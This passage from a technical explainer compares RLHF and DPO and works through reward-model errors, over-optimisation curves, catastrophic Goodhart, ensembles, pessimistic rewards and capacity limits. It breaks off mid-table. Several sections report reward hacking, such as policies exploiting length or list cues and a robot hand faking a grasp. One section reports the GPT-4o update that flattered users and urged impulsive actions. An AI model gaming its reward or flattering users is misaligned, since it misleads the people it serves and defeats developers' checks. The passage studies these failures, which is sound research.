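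- **Labellers disagree in informative proportions.** A pair with a single label is always unanimous, and nothing in DPO's loss then tells the gap where to stop. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* relays the argument of IPO's inventors that a separate reward model acts as an important regulariser here, one that DPO removes. IPO avoids the problem by maximising the probability of being preferred, which can't exceed 1, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no upper limit, as *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) points out.

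- **One reward per response can describe what people want.** Swamy and colleagues themselves call the Bradley–Terry model unreasonable for labels pooled from many raters. If this is the only assumption that fails, RLHF and DPO still reach the same policy, but it is the best policy for a reward that nobody holds.

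## How does optimisation magnify the errors of a reward model?

A reward model can predict labels well and still be a poor target for optimisation, because its accuracy is an average over responses like those in the dataset. Optimisation makes the policy favour whatever scores highest, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. As optimisation continues, the result depends more on the reward model's largest mistakes.

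### Where the errors come from

Some of a reward model's errors come from its training labels. With too few labels, much of what the model learns is due to chance. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size did little better than guessing until they had about 2,000 comparisons. Training for four passes over the same data instead of one made no difference to the gold reward, but using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

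Labels are also noisy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar et al., 2023) puts typical agreement between human annotators at 60–75%. More labels reduce the effect of random mistakes but not of mistakes that labellers share, such as taking confidence for accuracy or favouring flattery. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Labellers also have different tastes, which a single score per response can't represent. All these problems are in the labels, so they affect every method trained on them, including DPO.

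Other errors arise when developers fit the reward model. A network may be too small to represent the preferences. Gao and colleagues excluded two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters because their accuracy was close to chance. A network may also rely on a spurious cue, a feature that accompanies quality in the dataset without causing it. Longer answers are often more informative, so a reward model can fit many labels by favouring length. In other experiments with the InstructGPT setup, Gao and colleagues saw optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

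Finally, the labels don't determine how a reward model should score text unlike the training pairs, so those scores can depend on the random seed used in pretraining. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* with T5, a family of Google language models. They pretrained it five times from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, and then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same labels. On the two tasks with human preference labels, the accuracy of the resulting 25 reward models on held-out pairs had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs were used to pick the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time.

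DPO's implicit reward also comes from a finite network and the same pairs, so DPO doesn't automatically avoid these errors.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that had been trained with a misspecified reward. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

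OpenAI gave two explanations within a week. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the fuller account of 2 May, it named a specific signal, an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Its "early assessment" was that this and other changes, including ones involving memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. Together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so it probably amplified the shift. The account doesn't identify the primary signal or the reinforcement learning algorithm.

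In a comment reproduced in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, former OpenAI researcher Ryan Lowe called it "risky" to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

A thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer, which doesn't always mean the answer was good. This flaw is in the labels, so training directly on the ratings could have produced the same tendency to agree with users. It also weakened OpenAI's checks. The company tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but they presumably liked agreeable answers just as the users whose ratings had shaped the reward did. Offline evaluations also looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no pre-release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

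The case is good evidence that a misspecified reward can go undetected in an experienced developer's tests. It is weaker evidence of over-optimisation, because OpenAI published no reward curves and attributes the problem to the mix of signals rather than to too much training against one of them.

### One wrong score

Suppose again, as in the toy case, that all the labels compare A with B. The reward model scores A and B correctly, at 1 and 0. It has no labels for C and gives it a score of 3, but C's true reward is −1.

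In the formula for the best policy, C's factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is $e^{3/\beta}$ when it should be $e^{-1/\beta}$. The four-point error therefore makes C's weight too large by a factor of $e^{4/\beta}$, which is about 7 at β = 2, about 55 at β = 1 and about 3,000 at β = 0.5. The effect of the same scoring error on the policy grows exponentially as β falls.

| | Reference | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
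| Probability of A | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Probability of B | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Probability of C | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| Average proxy reward | 0.56 | 0.78 | 1.14 | 2.28 |
| Average true reward | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.43 | −0.36 |
| True reward if C's score were correct | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

A little optimisation helps despite the error, because most of the probability that B loses goes to A. The true reward peaks at a β of about 2.1, and below about 1.2 the policy is worse than the reference. The proxy reward keeps rising as β falls, so a developer who watches only that number sees steady improvement. Checking the reward model against held-out labels wouldn't reveal the error either, because those labels also compare only A with B.

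Best-of-N sampling has the same weakness, because it now picks C whenever C is among the N samples. With N = 4, C rarely appears, and the average true reward is 0.79. With N = 15, C has a 26% chance of appearing, and the average drops just below the reference policy's 0.48. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a score of 1.1 for C would do as much damage as a score of 3.

### Measuring the rise and fall

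Gao and colleagues ran the founding experiment on this effect in language models. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward model and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-N, and tracked the gold reward.

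It rose and then fell, along curves that two simple formulas describe well. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and let $R$ be the gain in gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, $a$ measures how much each step away from the initial policy adds to the gain at first, and $b$ measures how fast that amount declines. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and falls to zero at $d = a/b$, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and falls to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinite slope.

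The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6. The formula then accurately predicted new results up to N = 60,000, a divergence of about 10.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $b$, and for reinforcement learning $a$ stayed constant across sizes, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More labels also raised the gold reward, though less regularly. A larger policy made little difference. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it performed better to begin with, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This result is tentative because only two policy sizes were compared.

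Random noise in the scores can't easily explain the fall. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy reward then selects partly for quality and partly for favourable noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, the gold reward rises half as much as the proxy reward, but it still rises with further optimisation. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the reward model's training distribution, where cues such as length no longer indicate quality, as in the extreme case of the miscored C.

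The researchers found that a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward. Like early stopping, the penalty affected where a run ended on the gold reward curve but didn't change the curve itself. The researchers warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. If it holds more widely, a developer who uses a penalty still has to find where the gold reward peaks, and can't tell that from the proxy reward.

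Because the labels agreed perfectly with the gold reward, the setup leaves out another error that real pipelines have. Their labels can also fail to match human intent, which is the kind of mismatch behind the GPT-4o case.

### How much improvement the labels can support

Aouad and colleagues argue that the best achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the data and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows.

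The argument uses a simplified world. Every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of all responses suitable. The reference policy chooses among suitable responses without knowing their rewards. For any other policy,

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

$K$ limits the gain because very good responses are rare under the reference policy. An inequality from information theory bounds the gain by $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$, and minimising this bound over $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

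$M$ limits how well the policy can do because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit a given prompt. The labels give no information about other responses, so picking an unlabelled one gains nothing on average. The policy therefore can't do better than the best of about $2pM$ random draws from a normal distribution, and the expected maximum of $n$ such draws grows only as $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$.

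A developer could come close to this ceiling by choosing about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and comparing every pair. This gives a complete ranking, and the policy picks the highest-ranked suitable response. Ranking only $\sqrt{2M}$ responses roughly halves the logarithm, so for large datasets and budgets the gain is within a factor of √2 of the ceiling.

Returns on labelling therefore diminish quickly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The formula also suggests increasing $K$ in step with $\log(pM)$, since a smaller budget misses possible gains and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Because the upper bound doesn't depend on how a policy uses the labels, it applies to DPO as well as RLHF.

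The bound levels off and never falls. In the proof, the proxy is the exact average of the gold reward given the labels, and maximising such an average can't lower the expected gold reward. The decline seen in practice must come from real reward models, whose scores for unfamiliar responses can be systematically too high.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and formed 300 pairs per prompt. The datasets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the peak gold reward from best-of-N sampling on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. They also reweighted those responses in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$, which imitates the optimum of KL-regularised reinforcement learning.

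With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward. Curves in $\sqrt{M}$ and $M$ explained 80.3% and 57.1%, so the slow growth is well supported. The square root is less certain, because a curve in plain $\log M$ explained 99.0% and the difference wasn't significant. With both larger proxies and noiseless labels, the square root fit significantly better. Noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, reduced the fit to between 94.7% and 96.3%.

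The researchers simulated the labels and trained no policy, so the experiment leaves out whatever PPO adds by sampling and updating. Larger datasets also contained more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest, so the curves don't separate the value of more comparisons from that of more varied ones. The theory also fits the experiment loosely because none of the test responses appeared in any comparison, and in the simplified world labels carry no information about such responses. Real reward models do generalise to new text, and the fraction $p$ is only a simplified representation of how well they do so.

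### When a KL penalty cannot help

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can give no protection if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error grows.

Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$ under the reference policy. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that raises their frequency to 1% increases its average proxy reward by at least 10, at a KL divergence of only about 0.15. Producing errors above a million once in 100,000 responses gives the same increase at a KL divergence of about 0.0003. By going further into the tail, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its KL divergence stays close to zero. With a light tail, such as a chance of $e^{-t}$, each of these two changes requires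 a KL divergence of about 10.

For heavy-tailed rewards, the penalised objective has no maximum at any β. The partition function $Z(x)$ is infinite, so the formula for the best policy no longer works. Some policies have an enormous proxy reward but are no better than the reference policy in true reward, because they differ from it only in rare responses whose scores are almost all error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They acknowledge that training may not find these policies.

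They also prove that lowering β raises the true reward without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, which must itself be light-tailed and unbounded. To see which theorem applies, they examined two open reward models. The larger one's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, which suggests light tails. They also searched for adversarial text, but producing the best result 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only a few hundredths of a point, at a KL divergence of 13.35. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out heavy tails.

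If errors really are light-tailed, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depend on the true reward. Suppose a proxy is very noisy on mediocre responses and exact on excellent ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores go mostly to mediocre responses with errors that happen to raise their scores. The miscored C is a simpler case, since the only error is a large one on the worst response. Kwa and colleagues also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors that the open models lack.

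Limiting the reward rules out the catastrophic case, because a bounded score has no heavy tail, but it can introduce another error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one if its rewards were clipped. A limit also doesn't correct moderate errors like C's score of 3.

### Ensembles of reward models

Training several reward models with different random seeds may expose errors that depend on the seed. Coste and colleagues trained five such models on the same data and compared three ways of combining their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose four models score C correctly at −1 and one scores it at 3. The average is −0.2, the lowest score is −1, and the average minus half the variance is −1.48. Any of these would keep C below A and B.

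They followed Gao and colleagues' setup, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of up to 1.3 billion parameters. In some runs, they also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 responses, neither taking the ensemble's lowest score nor penalising variance led to over-optimisation. Ensembles improved the final gold reward over single reward models by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Averaging the scores still led to over-optimisation when labels were noisy.

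With PPO, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward. So an ensemble can let a policy move further from the reference safely, which a KL penalty alone can't do.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference labels. They compared ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared one pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning. In best-of-N sampling on summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model scored the selected summary above the fine-tuned model's own output 85.3% of the time for single reward models, 87.3% for ensembles that shared a pretrained model, and 90% for separately pretrained ensembles. Separate pretraining helps, but few developers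 could afford to pretrain a model five times for this purpose.

Even the more varied ensembles missed errors that all their members shared. If all five reward models score C at 3, every way of combining those scores also gives 3. After PPO training for helpfulness, about half of the assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the dataset. Summaries became twice as long and copied more from the source. Training for factual accuracy instead made summaries shorter, with fewer numbers, because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

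The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Coste and colleagues created label noise by flipping labels at random, which favours no particular style of answer. Human labels can be consistently biased, for example slightly towards longer summaries, and every reward model trained on them can learn that bias. Eisenstein and colleagues add that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near familiar data but tend to underestimate it far away, where optimisation pushes the policy. Their result applies better to a dataset of human labels, although their judges were also models. A judge not trained on the preference data detected more reward hacking than one that was.

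Later work has mostly reduced the compute that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaced three full reward models with one network that has three output layers. Under PPO this achieved a similar gold reward, and it needed one pass over the training data, whereas each full model had three. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other designs, including ensembles of small adapters on a shared network, reward models with averaged parameters, and mixtures of experts, which send each input to specialised parts of a network. It notes that the mixtures generally take more compute to run. These designs can reduce errors that differ from one network to another, but they add no information about a consistent bias in the labels.

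### Pessimistic rewards

An ensemble is a rough way of asking how bad a response might be, given the labels. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, answer the question more exactly for rewards that are a linear function of known features. They take the set $\mathcal{C}$ of all reward functions that fit the labels almost as well as the best one. They then judge each policy by the least favourable member of that set:

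$$\hat{J}(\pi) = \min_{r \in \mathcal{C}}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y) - r_0\big]$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward that the same function gives to a fixed baseline. The baseline is needed because comparisons determine only differences between rewards. In the toy case, the labels determine A's advantage over B but not C's reward. If B is the baseline, the least favourable reward function gives C a very low reward, so the policy chooses A.

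Zhu and colleagues prove that this caution can be necessary. They construct a problem with four actions in which a policy that simply maximises the best-fitting reward falls short of the optimum by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the reward is fitted to. The pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. The failing policy has no KL penalty, so the example is harsher than ordinary RLHF.

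The guarantee requires coverage: the dataset must be informative about the responses that the best policy would give. Pessimism would have rejected C even if C had been the best answer. The method's inventors acknowledge that it may also be impossible to apply directly to neural networks, because it is hard to list every network that fits the labels well. They suggest the KL penalty in InstructGPT as a practical substitute, since it keeps the policy near familiar text.

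A KL penalty is an imperfect substitute because it penalises responses that are improbable under the reference policy, whether or not the labels cover them. When the preference pairs come from other models, as they often do in public datasets, a response can be common under the reference policy and still be unlike anything the labellers judged. Eisenstein and colleagues also object that the set $\mathcal{C}$ reflects only the uncertainty due to a limited number of comparisons. It treats the pretrained features as fixed, but they found in their experiments that these features vary between pretraining runs in ways that matter.

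### Fresh labels

The most direct remedy is to ask people to judge the policy's new responses, which a static dataset doesn't allow. In the toy case, a few dozen comparisons of A with C would be enough, since 88% of labellers prefer A and the reward model would soon stop scoring C at 3. New labels help more when the pairs are well chosen. Zhu and colleagues point out that their analysis identifies which comparisons the existing data covers worst, which here are those involving C.

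Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and fits a new reward model to fresh labels before each one. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final gain is

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

This adds $b\,d\log k$ compared with a single stage. Each doubling of the number of stages therefore adds about $0.69\,b\,d$, and policies that move far from the start benefit most. The researchers didn't test this prediction and expect it to fail once the stages become very short. Fresh labels leave $a$ unchanged, so they don't recover the part of the proxy reward lost to random noise.

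New labels correct a reward model only where the labellers judge well. The thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o update came from ChatGPT users, and continuing to collect them would have kept rewarding the model for agreeing with users.

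## Which method loses more when its model cannot represent the true preferences?

Some rewards are too complicated for a given network to represent, however many labels it trains on. In RLHF, either the reward model or the policy can be too weak. DPO has only the policy, which also has to act as the reward model. Theorists who compared the two methods under such limits reached conclusions that seem to conflict, mostly because they made different assumptions about which network is too weak.

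### Error bounds for linear models

In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) derived bounds on how far each method falls short. They used simple models in which each response has a list of numerical features, such as its length. The reward model computes a weighted sum of $d_R$ features. The policy gives each response a probability proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of $d_P$ features. They assumed that the $n$ comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model and that every optimisation is exact.

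The shortfall is the difference between a policy's average true reward and the highest average that any policy could reach. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the measure ignores the KL penalty. Without constants, logarithmic factors and factors for how well the labelled pairs cover the features, the bounds are

$$\text{RLHF:}\;\; \beta K + \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} + 2\varepsilon \qquad\qquad \text{DPO:}\;\; \beta K + \frac{d_P}{\beta n} + \min\big(2\varepsilon,\; \beta K'\big)$$

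The term $\beta K$ is the loss caused by the KL penalty, where $K$ is the divergence of the highest-reward policy from the reference policy. RLHF can avoid this loss by setting β to zero when it trains the policy, but DPO can't, because β is also in the denominator of its next term.

The middle term is the error from having a limited number of labels. For RLHF, it falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many labels. For DPO at a fixed $\beta$, it falls in proportion to $1/n$, because the penalised objective is nearly flat around its optimum. A reward error of size $e$ shifts the policy's log-probabilities by about $e/\beta$ but lowers that objective by only about $e^2/\beta$, and $e^2$ is roughly $d_P/n$.

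The last term comes from the mismatch between the model and the true preferences. Even the best weighted sum of features may get some rewards wrong, by at most ε for any response. RLHF's bound includes 2ε, which more labels don't reduce. DPO's bound can replace this with $\beta K'$, where $K'$ is the divergence between the best policy the model can represent and the true optimum under the KL penalty. A developer can shrink $\beta K'$ by lowering β as the dataset grows, and setting β to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ keeps the label error from growing too large as β falls.

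Suppose both models have 100 features, ε is 0.05, and $K$ and $K'$ are both 1. RLHF uses β = 0, and DPO uses the tuned value.

| | RLHF, n = 10,000 | DPO, n = 10,000 | RLHF, n = 1,000,000 | DPO, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Cost of the KL penalty | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Error from limited labels | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mismatch | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
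| Total | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

These figures ignore constants, so a developer can't use them to calculate how many labels DPO would need to overtake RLHF. They show only that RLHF's total levels off at 0.1 while DPO's keeps falling.

That advantage depends on the theorem's uneven assumption that the reward model cannot represent the true reward but the policy can still represent the optimum. Read strictly, this makes $K'$ zero. The theorem also caps the size of the policy's weights, and the weights that the optimum requires grow in proportion to $1/\beta$. If β were low enough, the policy could therefore no longer represent the optimum.

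The bounds also overstate the difference between the methods when there is no mismatch. If the reward model and the policy use the same features and the same β, the equivalence theorems imply that both methods return the same policy, so their true errors can't fall at different rates. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that the two methods need the same number of samples in this kind of model. Once β is tuned, DPO's label error becomes $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which has the same form as RLHF's $\sqrt{d_R/n}$. The difference then depends on whether the policy needs more features than the reward model.

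### Four combinations of strong and weak models

Shi and colleagues also consider cases where the policy model is too weak. They assume unlimited labels and exact optimisation, so any difference between the methods comes from what their models can represent. They judge a policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty, the objective from which both methods derive.

One example, adapted from their proofs, covers all four combinations. Suppose a question has three possible answers. The long and short answers are good, each with a true reward of 12, and the medium-length answer is bad, with a true reward of 0. The reference policy gives each answer a probability of one third, the labels cover all three pairs equally, and β is 1.

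A weak model can distinguish answers only by length. If a weak policy multiplies the odds of the long answer over the medium one by some factor, it must divide the odds of the short answer over the medium one by the same factor. Similarly, a weak reward model must score the medium answer halfway between the other two. The example also limits the weak policy to log odds of at most 4 between the long and short answers, in either direction. The table gives the score of the resulting policy.

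| | Adequate policy | Weak policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Adequate reward model** | RLHF 11.59, DPO 11.59 | RLHF 9.93, DPO 8.00 |
| **Weak reward model** | RLHF 8.00, DPO 11.59 | RLHF 8.00, DPO 8.00 |

When both models are adequate, the two methods tie, as expected from the equivalence theorems. Both policies choose the long or short answer almost every time.

**Only the policy is too weak.** RLHF learns the correct reward and then looks for the best policy that the model can represent. A weak policy can't favour both good answers over the bad one, but it can give up one of them. RLHF raises the long answer to 87%, lets the short one fall to 2%, and thereby cuts the bad answer from 33% to 12%. (Favouring the short answer would do equally well.)

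DPO instead chooses the policy whose implicit rewards best predict the labels. Comparisons of long with medium answers favour longer ones, comparisons of short with medium favour shorter ones, and labellers split evenly between long and short. These effects cancel, so DPO returns the reference policy regardless of the reward's size or the value of β. RLHF can never do worse than DPO here, because by definition it finds the best available policy. The reward need not be extreme, since RLHF moves away from the reference once the reward gap exceeds 3β, which is only 0.3 at β = 0.1.

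Online DPO doesn't necessarily help. Shi and colleagues prove that in this example it also returns the reference policy, even with PILAF, a rule for choosing pairs meant to make online DPO's updates resemble RLHF's. New samples change how often each pair appears, but training still fits the policy to preferences it can't represent.

**When only the reward model is too weak**, the same cancellation happens inside it. It gives all three answers equal scores, so RLHF has nothing to optimise. DPO learns directly from the labels without a reward model, so with unlimited labels and an adequate policy it always reaches the optimum, and RLHF can at best tie. Developers sometimes choose a reward model much smaller than the policy. InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters, while its reward model had only 6 billion.

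When neither the reward model nor the policy can represent the true preferences, but both can represent exactly the same rewards, RLHF and offline DPO fit the same function to the same labels and return the same policy. Online DPO can then do better than either. Suppose the long answer has a reward of 24, the short one 12 and the medium one 0. Offline DPO gives the long answer a probability of 59% and scores 15.6. The comparisons of short with medium lower that probability because they favour shorter answers. As online DPO makes the long answer more common, those comparisons become rare in its fresh samples. The long answer's probability rises to 87%, the highest the weak policy allows, and the score rises to 20.3.

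When the reward model and the policy have different limits, either RLHF or DPO can do better. Shi and colleagues prove this with small constructed cases, some of them contrived. In one, the only reward the reward model can represent is wrong, but it happens to push the policy away from the bad answer, so RLHF beats DPO. In another, the reward model exaggerates a reward gap and pushes a restricted policy too far, so RLHF loses, but by less than five millionths of a reward point. The proofs give little indication of how much a developer could lose.

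### Why the policy may have the harder task

Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is more likely than the reward model to be unable to represent the true preferences, even when both come from the same pretrained network, because the policy has more to represent.

A reward model has to judge only finished responses. A policy chooses one token at a time, so it needs to know how promising each unfinished response is. With $s_t$ again for the prompt and the tokens written so far, the optimal policy chooses its next token by

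$$\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)\, e^{\,q^*(s_t,\,y_t)/\beta}$$

For the last token, $q^*$ is the reward of the whole response. For any earlier token, it is a kind of average over the ways the reference policy might continue:

$$q^*(s_t, y_t) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\,y_{t+1} \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[e^{\,q^*(s_{t+1},\,y_{t+1})/\beta}\Big]$$

Suppose answers have two words and earn a reward of 1 if the second word is the correct number, and 0 otherwise. After "Exactly", the reference policy writes the correct number 90% of the time, and after "Roughly", only 10%. At β = 1, the values of $q^*$ for these two openings are 0.93 and 0.16. The optimal policy therefore multiplies the odds of "Exactly" over "Roughly" by about 2.2, although the reward does not depend on the first word. A reward model needs only one rule to check the number, while the policy needs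 a separate value for every possible opening, which depends on what the reference policy tends to write next.

RLHF's policy also has to represent these values, but PPO can estimate them without labels by sampling continuations and scoring them, whereas DPO has to extract them from the preference pairs. Relatedly, Nika and colleagues extend their bounds to sequences of decisions, where they expect the reward to need far fewer dimensions than the policy.

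Shi and colleagues turn the idea into a theorem about two-token responses. The reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features, and the reward for the second token is already known. Such a reward is called sparse because most of its weights are zero. But the policy's weights for the first token must also account for how the reference policy will choose the second token, and that makes most of them nonzero. Measured by the average squared error in the reward gaps between labelled pairs, and ignoring constants, the results are

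$$\text{reward model:}\;\; \frac{k \log d}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{DPO:}\;\; \frac{d}{n}$$

With $d$ = 1,000, $k$ = 10 and a million labels, that is 0.00007 for the reward model and 0.001 for DPO, a ratio of about 14. The DPO figure is a worst-case lower limit for any way of fitting the DPO model.

The reward model reaches $k \log d / n$ only if training finds the best fit among all rewards that use at most $k$ features. There are about $10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 features from 1,000, which is too many to try. Shi and colleagues also analyse a practical method, which adds a penalty on the total size of the weights. Its guaranteed error is $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$, or 0.008 in the example, which is worse than DPO's. This holds whenever the lower limit for DPO applies, because that limit requires $n$ to be at least about $d^2$, and for datasets that large, $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$ is always greater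 than $d/n$. The practical method may do better than its guarantee, but the theorem doesn't show that it beats DPO.

Real rewards may also be less sparse than the one in the example. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that reward models can work well with 4.2% to 7.5% of their features. At 5% of 1,000 features, $k \log d$ is about 345, only about three times smaller than $d$. The theorem doesn't extend directly to three or more tokens, though Shi and colleagues expect the intuition to carry over.

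The result is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the reward model gets no additional information from the labels and instead benefits from prior knowledge that the reward is sparse. In this task, a method could in principle calculate the second token's contribution from the reference policy, subtract it, and then look for a sparse policy as well, but ordinary DPO doesn't do this.

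### A test on GPT-2

To test the four combinations, Shi and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) on 5,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe answers. They used an existing harmlessness model as the gold reward. They then compared RLHF with online DPO on 10,000 prompts, repeating every run with three random seeds.

In the runs with an adequate reward model, RLHF used the gold reward itself. The weak reward model was a copy of the fine-tuned model, trained on safety comparisons with updates only to its last block of layers and its output layer. Training could change all the parameters of an adequate policy, but the first half of a weak policy's blocks were frozen.

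| Reward model | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Adequate | RLHF pulls ahead as the reward scale grows |
| Adequate | Weak | RLHF does better |
| Weak | Adequate | Online DPO does better |
| Weak | Weak | Online DPO does better |

The first row uses rewards multiplied by 0.4, 1 and 4. Shi and colleagues had predicted that the gap would widen, because online DPO's loss approximates the RLHF objective less well when rewards are large. They attribute the result in the last row to a reward model weaker than the policy.

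The results match the theory, but the experiment did not compare PPO with DPO on a static dataset. Online DPO got its preference probabilities from the gold reward for every new pair. In the runs with a weak reward model, it therefore had a more accurate preference signal than RLHF, which may explain much of its advantage. For stability, the RLHF runs also replaced PPO with a regression loss that fits differences in implicit reward to differences in reward on freshly sampled pairs.

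In a further experiment, closer to the static case, the researchers trained DPO and a separate reward model on the same 1,000 to 9,000 labels for two kinds of preference, "better" and "safer". With fewer labels, the separate model's rewards were more accurate than DPO's implicit rewards. This supports the claim that a policy learns rewards less efficiently than a separate model, but both used the same lightly tuned training settings, which may have suited one better than the other. The experiment also compared only the rewards, not the policies that would result from them.

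### When the choice of pairs decides the outcome

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) argue in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO is normally misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. Their reason is that a language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses.

They show that DPO chooses, among the implicit rewards $\hat r$ that the policy can represent, the one that minimises

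$$\sum_{(y,\,y')} n_{y,y'}\; \mathrm{KL}\Big(P_{r}(y \succ y') \;\Big\|\; P_{\hat r}(y \succ y')\Big)$$

Here $P_r$ is the true chance of preferring one response to the other, $P_{\hat r}$ is the chance that the implicit reward predicts, and $n_{y,y'}$ is the number of times labellers compared the pair. If the policy can represent the true reward, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, DPO can reduce errors on some pairs only by leaving errors on others, and the counts determine which pairs have those errors.

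Their main example fits the weak policy that can use only length. The true rewards are now 3 for the short answer, 2 for the long one and 1 for the medium one, and the reference policy again gives each a probability of one third. At β = 1, these are the policies that result:

| Training | Long | Short | Medium | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
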